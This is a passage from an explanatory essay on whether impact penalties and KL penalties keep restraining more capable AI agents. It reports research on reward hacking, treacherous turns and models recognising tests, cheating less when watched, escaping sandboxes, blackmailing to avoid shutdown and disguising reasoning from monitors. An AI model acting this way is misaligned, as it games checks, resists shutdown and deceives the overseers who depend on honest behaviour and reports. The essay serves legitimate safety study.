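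Turner accepted that engineers would still have to judge the ratio informally, but thought this was better than hoping the penalty was severe enough. His final formula makes a high ratio hard to defend, because it can give the same penalty to a harmless plan, such as ordering a spare part, and a catastrophic one, such as seizing an industry.

Greater capability can also help, because the successor may find better harmless plans. Suppose it finds a reasonable plan with a value of 0.9 and an impact of 1.2. At a λ of 0.4, this plan scores 0.42, which just beats the catastrophe's 0.4. If the engineers start with a high λ and gradually lower it, the first plan the agent chooses is the reasonable one, at a λ of 0.75. The old λ still prevents the catastrophe here because the agent's harmless plans improved along with its harmful ones. The theorem doesn't establish whether that will usually happen.

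### Bounded value and long horizons

In a comment on Turner's post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. The plan's utility would outweigh its penalty at any λ the engineers were likely to try. Turner replied that the theorem limits utility to between 0 and 1.

How much more impact a catastrophe needs to satisfy the condition depends on how much output earns the maximum value of 1. Suppose a reasonable plan makes 100 tonnes of paperclips and the most productive plan makes a million. If value is proportional to output, the reasonable plan is worth only 0.0001, and a catastrophe needs more than 10,000 times that plan's impact to satisfy the condition. A more capable agent could raise the maximum output again, which would raise the required ratio. The engineers can avoid this by awarding the maximum value for a modest output. If 200 tonnes earns a value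 of 1 and further paperclips earn nothing, the reasonable plan is worth 0.5 no matter how capable the agent is.

Hobson preferred a hard limit on impact to a penalty that the agent can trade against reward. A hard limit does better in the worked case. If the engineers raise it slowly from zero, the agent chooses the reasonable plan when the limit reaches 1, and it can't choose the new catastrophe until the limit reaches 1.5. Turner thought that subtracting a penalty tends to keep catastrophes further away. He also said there were good theoretical reasons against hard limits, but he did not give them in his reply.

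An agent that plans further ahead may also need a higher λ. The stepwise inaction baseline counts each change once, so the agent is penalized once for gaining power but may benefit from that power every day afterwards. Suppose that buying a rival factory incurs a penalty of 4 and earns an extra reward of 0.1 a day. An agent that plans ten days ahead expects to gain 1, so it doesn't buy the factory, but an agent that plans a year ahead expects to gain 36.5, so it does. A λ tuned for the first agent could therefore be far too low for the second.

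### The KL penalty and very large errors

The KL penalty has a much longer record on real models than any impact penalty. Developers often train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people like. Asking people about every answer would take too long, so a second model, the reward model, learns from people's comparisons of answers and scores new ones. The reward model is always somewhat wrong. To keep the language model from exploiting the reward model's errors, developers subtract the KL penalty from the score. It penalizes the language model for departing from a reference model, usually the language model before this second stage of training.

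The penalty is a number β, which does the same job as λ, multiplied by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give answer x. Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer one time in a thousand. If the trained model always gives it, the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the trained model gives it one time in a hundred, and the relative probabilities of its other answers are unchanged, the divergence is about 0.014 nats.

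*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. It proves that the penalty's success can depend on how often the error is extremely large. An error is called heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example.

When the error is heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by giving hugely overrated answers slightly more often. The table compares an error whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ with one whose chance is e^(−x). In every case, the change raises the average reward by at least 10.

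| Change in the model's answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 happen one time in a hundred | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Errors above 1,000,000 happen one time in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can make its exploits rarer and larger until the penalty almost vanishes. Its answers are then no more valuable to people than the reference model's. Raising β doesn't solve the problem, because β multiplies a KL divergence close to zero. With the light tail, the same trick always produces a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the true value without limit.

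"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested whether the scores of two open reward models had light or heavy tails. It scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, then searched for text with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. A model that used the highest-scoring sequence found one time in a hundred would incur about 13 nats of divergence and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is fairly reassuring about those two models, but there were more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so the search couldn't rule out others with much higher scores.

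Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true value follows a bell curve around 0 and the reward model errs only on middling answers (true value between −1 and 1). The errors average zero and are light-tailed, but they have twice the spread of the true values, so the highest scores go mostly to middling answers that the reward model overrated. As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that reach it falls towards 0.

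The paper doesn't show that training will find these exploits, which are one of many families of high-scoring policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow during training. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training with imperfect reward models has worked so far.

### A reference model that is too open-minded

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different weakness. The penalty is meant to keep an agent close to the behaviour of people we trust, but in practice it measures distance from a model's predictions of what people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor can't rule out much, so it gives some probability to actions that those people would never take.

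Suppose a trusted engineer would never lock her colleagues out of the factory, but the reference model assigns this a probability of one in a million. If the agent has a single opportunity to do it and takes it, the KL divergence from the reference model is only about 14 nats, while the divergence from the engineer herself would be infinite.

The theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such hypothesis is that people will behave as they always have until a certain event first happens, and will then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Until the event happens, this hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as the sensible one, that people will carry on as before, so no amount of earlier data can favour the sensible one. If its program is 30 bits longer, the predictor gives it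 about a billionth of the sensible hypothesis's weight. An agent can then act on it for the rest of its life and incur a total penalty of about 21 nats.

Cohen and colleagues proved an upper limit on the divergence needed for a nearly optimal policy. The limit depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the new event and a number that sets how close to optimal the policy must be. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts, or on how decent the people in the training data were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does this extremely slowly.

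A weaker agent under a KL penalty might behave well only because it can't find a policy that misbehaves and still scores well despite the penalty. A penalty weight β tuned on that agent might therefore not restrain a stronger one.

The accompanying experiment used Mixtral, a language model that was nearly state of the art in 2024. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text).

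With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half marks. The agent used most of its budget near the start of the conversation, and staying silent after that added very little divergence. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a limit on the average divergence per token would have been misleading. With 10 nats, the agent only partly switched to silence. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who behaved this way. A language model that compared the transcripts rated the untrained model above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

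Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty but found no strength that worked. When the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning to do anything useful. They therefore gave the agent a hard budget, the kind of limit Hobson wanted for impact, but this still allowed the silent teacher.

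The theorem covers an unrealistic predictor, and the agents in the experiment were too weak to show the full failure. The silent teacher was bad but not catastrophic, and silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being the best strategy. But the experiment supports an important step of the argument, that an agent can switch a reference model into simple behaviour that people would rarely display while staying within a small KL budget.

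### What carries over to impact penalties

The proof about heavy tails doesn't apply to an ordinary impact penalty. The KL penalty measures how much more often the agent does something than the reference model would, so a rare exploit can incur almost no penalty. An impact penalty instead measures an action's effects. Suppose seizing the wire industry earns a reward of 10 and incurs a penalty of 16. An agent that always tries it nets −6, and an agent that tries it one time in a thousand averages −0.006, so both would do better never to try it.

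The concern about extreme errors does carry over, because an impact penalty that is accurate on typical plans may still be far too small for a plan that earns an enormous reward. Limiting the reward protects against this in both settings, since a bounded reward can't be heavy-tailed. But the limit can distort the task. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with such a limit has no reason to care about the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

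The theorem about predictors doesn't apply directly either, because AUP compares the agent's action with doing nothing and doesn't predict what trusted people would do. But AUP relies on estimates of attainable utility, which a learned model may get badly wrong in situations it has never encountered.

As a remedy for the KL penalty, Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the open-minded predictor with a pessimistic one, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one plausible model rules an action out, the agent can't take it, and if too little is left to choose from, the agent asks a person for help. If the true model is among those considered, the agent stays at least as close to the trusted person as the penalty requires. The idea might be worth adapting to an impact penalty, which could use the highest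 of several plausible estimates of the agent's gain in power. However, nobody yet has a practical way to build the pessimistic predictor for large models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could hold back an agent's superhuman abilities.

### Varying capability and optimisation

Experiments published in January 2022 tested agents whose written reward did not quite match the true reward, which measured what their designers wanted. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the written reward and less of the true one. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply.

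This is direct evidence that break points exist for imperfect rewards, and it counts against spreading the risk evenly over all ten steps, as the engineer did. However, the experiments studied misspecified rewards, while an impact penalty is meant to limit the damage such rewards do.

Later in 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model optimises an imperfect reward model. They used a second, "gold" reward model to stand in for true reward. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it roughly followed the curve

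R(d) = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a is three times b, the gold reward peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats and is back at its starting level by about 400.

Larger language models gained less gold reward from optimisation than smaller ones, but they over-optimised by about the same amount, and their gold reward peaked at about the same KL divergence. This is one of the more hopeful results for tuning a limit on a weak model and keeping it for a stronger one. The result for the KL penalty was less hopeful, because at a given divergence the penalty raised the score from the imperfect reward model but did not measurably improve the gold reward.

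Two later papers extend *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which covered training with a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that have no separate reward model. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, which is one reason to expect better behaviour from stronger models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the premise that the peak must also depend on how many human comparisons went into the reward model, and examines how to set the KL budget accordingly. A budget that suits one reward model may therefore be too large for a less accurate one, even if the language model stays the same.

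*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares the KL penalty with an alternative that steers training away from places where a small change in the model would greatly change its reward. In one experiment, the researchers trained two small language models on school mathematics problems, with a third as the judge. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

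| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller model improved and the larger one collapsed. The larger model had 1.5 billion parameters, the same number as the judge checking its work. In the unpenalised runs that were examined, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse. These models are very small by current standards, and the figures for the larger one apparently come from single runs. Still, an engineer who had tested only the smaller model could easily have decided that no penalty was necessary.

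The KL penalty can also lower performance when the reward is hard to cheat. When an exact rule replaced the judge, the smaller model solved 52% of the problems without the penalty and 44% with it. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of some recent models have dropped the penalty for tasks with such rules, while others have kept it to make training more stable.

In another experiment, on following written instructions, the KL penalty improved results at all three model sizes tested, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength separately at each size. That makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the experiment therefore doesn't show whether the strength chosen for the smallest model would have worked for the largest.

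They also tried moving the baseline, by periodically replacing the reference model with the current version of the model being trained. They calculated that the best policy after several resets is the same as under a weaker penalty against the original reference. Ten resets, for example, are equivalent to dividing β by ten. A stepwise impact penalty also keeps moving its baseline, so it may permit a large total change through many small ones. In most of their tests, the resets still produced better results than the ordinary KL penalty, apparently because they led training toward outputs on which the reward model was more accurate.

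### Turning up the penalty

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, varied the strength of a penalty directly. They simulated 32 real sets of rules, on subjects such as airline tickets and drug patents, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. A language model with 30 billion parameters proposed strategies, and another model simulated the results and scored them. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes, but as it trained for higher scores, it rediscovered about 61% of those the authorities had closed. Four other open models rediscovered between 46% and 52%, and one with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 9 billion.

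The scoring rules already included penalties. In the social media simulation, a strategy earned a point for every thousand views but lost 10 points if the platform removed the content and 100 if it suspended the account. Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties by a λ of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left the gains unchanged. With a higher λ, the model took longer to find its first loophole but eventually found about as many, and even at a λ of 20 it rediscovered most of them.

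One reason may be that a strategy that avoids the penalty altogether scores the same at any λ. In the airline simulation, the airline could suspend a traveller's frequent-flyer account for breaking its terms. The model recommended hidden-city tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight to a further destination and leaves at the connection. It also advised travelling with only hand luggage and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings.

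Adding a KL penalty made little difference either. In three of the simulations, the model found 70% of the loopholes on average without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it, even though the strongest penalty was 500 times the weakest. Of the defences that Liu and colleagues tried in training, making the model's choices less random worked best, but the model still found 57% of the loopholes.

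The penalties in these simulations were fines for particular outcomes, like the lists of forbidden harms that AUP was meant to replace. A power penalty applies to the gain in power, so an agent couldn't escape it just by avoiding detection. If the penalty measures that gain, raising λ can still deter the agent, as it does in Turner's theorem. Liu and colleagues also counted every loophole the model found during training, so a higher λ may have made some loopholes less profitable without changing the count.

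## Agents that can tell a test from real use

Engineers could in principle catch most of the failures described so far by giving a more capable agent the chance to misbehave and watching what it does. This works only if the agent behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. An agent whose goals differ from its designers' may behave well only because it expects a test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the case where such an agent behaves well until nobody can stop it and then pursues its own goals.

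Later in Arbital's fable about the AI that makes people smile, the AI thinks of giving people heroin, but it remembers that the programmers rewrote its goal after the tickling. It expects to produce far more of what it counts as happiness if it keeps its present goal. So it gives nobody heroin and acts as reassuringly as it can until the programmers can no longer rewrite it.

In symbols, let V again be the value of the outcome to people, and let π be the policy the AI follows during testing. Write E_Q for an expectation based on the programmers' beliefs and E_P for one based on the AI's. A treacherous turn begins with

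E_Q[V | π] > 0 and E_P[V | π] < 0.

In this kind of deceit, the programmers expect a good outcome from a policy that the AI expects to end badly for them. A loophole that appears only because a stronger agent has more plans available doesn't involve such deceit.

### The con man's five-dollar bills

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, used an example to show why good behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that can tell a test from real use. A man is supposed to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you. On Tuesday, you try to reassure yourself by repeatedly asking him for five-dollar bills, and he hands them over, as either an altruist or a con man would.

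The likelihood ratio here is the probability that an altruist hands over the bill, divided by the probability that a con man does. If the altruist does so 99 times in 100 and the con man 98 times, the ratio is 1.01. Someone who initially thought the man had a 50% chance of being an altruist would raise that to only 50.3% after seeing him hand over a bill. If con men refused half the time, the ratio would be about 2, and each bill handed over would be useful evidence.

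The same calculation applies to the paperclip factory. Suppose an agent under a working penalty always passes the test. Under a faulty penalty, the agent recognises the test with probability q and then behaves well on purpose. If it doesn't recognise the test, it passes by luck with probability p. A pass then favours a working penalty by a ratio of

1 / (q + (1 − q)p)

The table uses p = 0.1. Its last column starts from the engineers' earlier confidence of 0.70 that the penalty works at the level they are testing.

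| q | Chance that a faulty penalty passes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Tests at one capability level cannot distinguish a robust penalty from one that fails at a higher level. They can show that the penalty works at the level tested, but when q is 0.9, a pass is very weak evidence even of that.

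Running more tests may not help. If the agent had an independent 0.9 chance of recognising each test, ten passes would be 2.6 times as likely with a working penalty as with a faulty one. But tests built by the same engineers tend to share the same giveaways. If the agent recognises all of the tests with probability q and otherwise recognises none, a faulty penalty passes any number of them with a probability of at least q. The ratio can then never exceed 1/q, which is 5 when q is 0.2 and 1.1 when q is 0.9.

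Test awareness also reduces what engineers can learn from testing more capable agents. In the ten-step calculation, passing every step up to the ninth raised confidence in the penalty to 71%. If instead agents up to step 5 never recognise a test, but agents beyond step 5 recognise one with a probability of 0.9, the same passes, with one test at each step, raise confidence to 33% by step 5 and only 37% by step 9.

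### When a penalised agent has something to hide

An agent that really acts on the penalised reward has no separate goal to conceal. If the formula correctly penalises gains in power, the agent does worse by gaining power whether or not an engineer is watching, so it has no reason to wait for the tests to end. The con-man argument applies to a penalised agent only if the training or the formula has gone wrong.

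Training may have taught the agent only to look restrained, since a trained system does not necessarily pursue the reward it was trained on. Suppose one agent has no interest in power, while another wants it but expects the engineers to retrain it if it tries to gain any. During training, both leave the rival factory alone and earn the same reward, so the reward does not select for the agent with no interest in power.

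The other possibility is that the penalty has a loophole and doesn't penalise the agent for hiding it. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty applies only to effects that differ from those of doing nothing, and doing nothing wouldn't reveal the loophole. If the agent has found a way to seize the wire industry with no measured gain in power, it can therefore conceal it without penalty.

Whether an agent that can tell a test from real use would avoid a loophole during testing depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose the loophole earns the agent a reward of 10 a day and honest work earns 0.9. Engineers close the loophole after one day if the agent uses it during the year of tests, but nobody ever closes it if the agent waits until the year is over. With a daily discount factor of 0.98, the agent does better to use the loophole on the first day, which exposes the fault, but with a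 factor of 0.99 it does better to wait. A clean test record is therefore better evidence about the penalty formula when it comes from a short-sighted agent than from a far-sighted one, provided both can find the loophole.

The gridworld and SafeLife agents had no concept of a test, so q was zero and none of this casts doubt on their results. Results become doubtful when agents can reason about the people who evaluate them, as a human-level agent certainly could.

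### Dangerous or uninformative tests

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that testing a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent is either dangerous or uninformative. To learn whether the agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to do so. The agent may take the opportunity if it is real, or notice if it is fake and behave well.

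They propose that governments prevent this situation by forbidding developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and by strictly controlling the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Michael Cohen was a fellow, quotes the proposal.

In the factory example, the safer test gives much weaker evidence. The engineers think there is a 30% chance that the penalty is faulty. If they offer the agent a real opportunity that it cannot tell from ordinary work, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of a working penalty, but there is a 27% chance that the agent takes the opportunity. If they offer a fake opportunity that the agent recognises nine times in ten, nothing can go wrong, but a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

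With a human-level agent, the engineers might reasonably accept the 27%, because they can still switch the agent off. They could not switch off the successor. The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree at human level, where a fairly realistic and fairly safe test may exist, and it becomes severe only above that level. The argument is only that tests are a poor way to find out whether a capable agent wants to escape, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

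### Danaher's objection

Danaher, who had earlier described the safety test objection, worried that on this reasoning no amount of evidence could show that an AI is safe. His paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) compares Bostrom's argument with one from the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, and that some suffering seems pointless, such as a deer dying in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Sceptical theists reply that we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Their critics answer that anyone who believed this would not know whether to rescue a dying child, because for all they knew the child's suffering served some greater good.

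Bostrom rejects a similar inference, that an AI is safe because it seems safe, and he also appeals to the gap between the AI's intelligence and ours. He allows that an AI might deliberately fail tests to hide how capable it is. Danaher points out that, if so, a dangerous AI could already exist, and he wonders whether Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson is waiting to act.

Danaher thinks this could lead to either of two conclusions, and he doesn't choose between them. Perhaps the treacherous turn is an absurd idea, a narrower version of David Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and engineers should keep relying on the cautious testing that has served them well. Or perhaps Bostrom is right, and people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and shut down AI research altogether.

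Yudkowsky's con man example was a reply to an early statement of this worry, and Arbital extends the reply to the paper. A con man has an obvious reason to cultivate a warm handshake, whereas it takes a strained argument to connect malaria with a greater good. An investor can doubt a charming stranger's proposal without doubting everything. She could trust an entrepreneur who had worn a thought recorder since birth, because the recording would include his first thought about how to fool thought recorders. The equivalent for an AI would be a permanent log of its reasoning, begun before it could form the intention to hide anything. The log would provide evidence beyond outward behaviour, but Bostrom doubts even this kind of evidence, because an AI that suspected surveillance might disguise its thinking.

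The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of Danaher's case. Unlike the sun, an agent with something to lose has an obvious reason to behave differently when people are watching. His objection works better against anyone who assumes that q is 1 for every AI and that nothing can lower it. If researchers can estimate q, a passed test still has some value whenever q is below 1, and nobody has to suspect a self-driving car of behaving differently during tests. But the estimates often depend on what the AI chooses to reveal.

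### How often models recognise tests

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tracked how often o3 wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test. These tests check for conduct such as lying or hiding abilities, and o3 is an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) explains that the study followed successive versions of o3 through part of the training meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. The share of attempts at alignment tests in which o3 made this remark rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of this kind. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model wasn't making the same remark everywhere.

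One of those tests is close to the concern behind a power penalty. The model fills in a supposedly private survey that will help decide what it may do in a later deployment. It must then send a copy to a safety board, which will refuse to upgrade the model if its answers look too power-seeking. As training went on, the model reasoned more about hidden checks and what the test would reward. Yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning, so a model can reason more about oversight without behaving any better in the test.

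Later training made the results harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight or rewards outside the scenario fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight, since both would produce much the same result.

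A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so what it writes gives only a minimum for q. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports internal traces of the difference between tests and real use in all six open models examined, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

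Asking a model directly whether a record comes from a test gives something closer to an upper limit on how often it would notice a test unprompted. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' scores mean that, given one record of each kind, they would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues reason that a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

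Larger models may be better at telling a test from real use. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which test awareness grew as a power law with model size. If that trend continues, q will be highest for the largest models, whose tests matter most.

The latest figures, from November 2026, are much higher than those for o3, though they come from different tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They tested whether six models would respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

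That gap matters as much as the higher figures, because good behaviour in tests misleads engineers when the agent can tell tests from real use. A model that always suspected a test would have a q near 1, but it would also restrain itself in real use, at least until it became sure that nobody was checking.

### What models do when they recognise one

The formula assumes that an agent always passes a test it recognises, but Hsu and Arnesen's results show that this can be wrong. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Success depended on what the model thought the test was measuring. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that it should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions and so thought it should ignore the warnings. The test cases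 matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

Wrong guesses don't make the test more useful if a well-behaved agent makes them too. Suppose that agents under working and faulty penalties both recognise the test with a probability of 0.9, and that half of those that do guess wrongly and fail. The agent under the working penalty then passes 55% of the time, and the agent under the faulty penalty passes 46% of the time. A pass is only 1.2 times as likely under the working penalty, and a failure is only 1.2 times as likely under the faulty one. If the agents couldn't recognise the test, a failure would be by far the more informative result, so test awareness also removes most of what engineers could learn from a failure.

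Anthropic's recent models seem to differ in how much they react to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), a LessWrong contributor, put Claude Fable 5.2 in a coding environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When an opening line identified the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a test labelled this way would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

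Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5.2, which did very well on a test of containment. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these results and that the two 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

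For a separate set of audits, Anthropic used readings of the models' internal states to judge how often a model's awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the resulting figures from the company's documentation. The table combines them with the sandbox results.

| Model | Test awareness shaped a choice | Used material outside the sandbox |
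|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate of test awareness, but Opus 5.5 left the sandbox far less often. That is some evidence that better results can have causes other than recognising the test, although the two columns come from different situations. The figures can't show how much of the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is real. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

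Engineers can lower q by making tests more like real work. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models took its simulations of ordinary use for tests about as rarely as they took real use for a test, and that they recognised traditional tests far more often. But according to Infobae, OpenAI has also warned that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can give away even a test built from real conversations, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The factory's engineers would therefore have to measure q again for the successor, which may be better than the first agent at hiding what it has noticed.

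## Crossing from weaker to stronger agents in small steps

In the ten-step calculation, the engineers at the paperclip factory tested more and more capable agents but never repaired the penalty. AI companies usually release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. If the engineers did the same, they could repair the penalty whenever it failed on a new agent and test it again before building the next one. Their evidence about a superintelligent agent would then come from an agent almost as capable. This is probably the best argument for expecting a penalty that works at human level to keep working above it.

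In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues from experience that developers can adjust their safeguards with each new model, because he expects AI systems that can do safety research at human level to come from many more small improvements. Early in 2025 he was worried because models from several companies cheated on programming tests, lied, or blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid shutdown. Anthropic tracks such behaviour with automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved better still.

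Anthropic measured its own models with a tool that Leike calls very imperfect. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what the models produce. His evidence therefore supports the claim that people can fix faults from one model to the next while they can still see those faults.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of the paper on heavy-tailed errors, gives reasons to expect the steps to stay small. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no new model will suddenly give its owner a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far followed smoothly from earlier ones.

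*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the argument about technology in general. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will get only one try at aligning a superintelligent AI. Cars and aircraft became safer because engineers built successive versions and corrected the faults they found. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through a long middle range of power, where they place Microsoft today because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't easily take over the world. They argue that people will be able to observe and correct problems while AI systems are in that range.

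### A theorem about small changes

None of these writers proves that safety carries over from one agent to a slightly stronger one. The nearest formal result comes from Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024). In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, they ask whether an agent that is safe in one environment is also safe in a similar one. They count an agent as safe if it eventually enters a safe state that it can never leave, such as being off. They chose this definition because a power-seeking agent will almost always avoid shutdown.

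An environment here consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to similar states afterwards. The distance between a state s₁ in one environment and a state s₂ in another is the largest value, over all actions a, of

c_R × |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + c_T × W(P₁(s₁, a), P₂(s₂, a))

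R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of each next state, and the weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. Turning P₁ into P₂ means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance between the two states.

Suppose an action earns 0.1 more in a new factory than in the old one. In the old factory, it always leads to the same state. In the new factory, it leads to an exact counterpart of that state 98% of the time and to a state at a distance of 0.5 from it 2% of the time. If c_R is 0.1 and c_T is 0.9, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.019 for this action. Gunter and colleagues compare two whole environments by matching each state with the closest state in the other environment and taking the largest distance between matched states.

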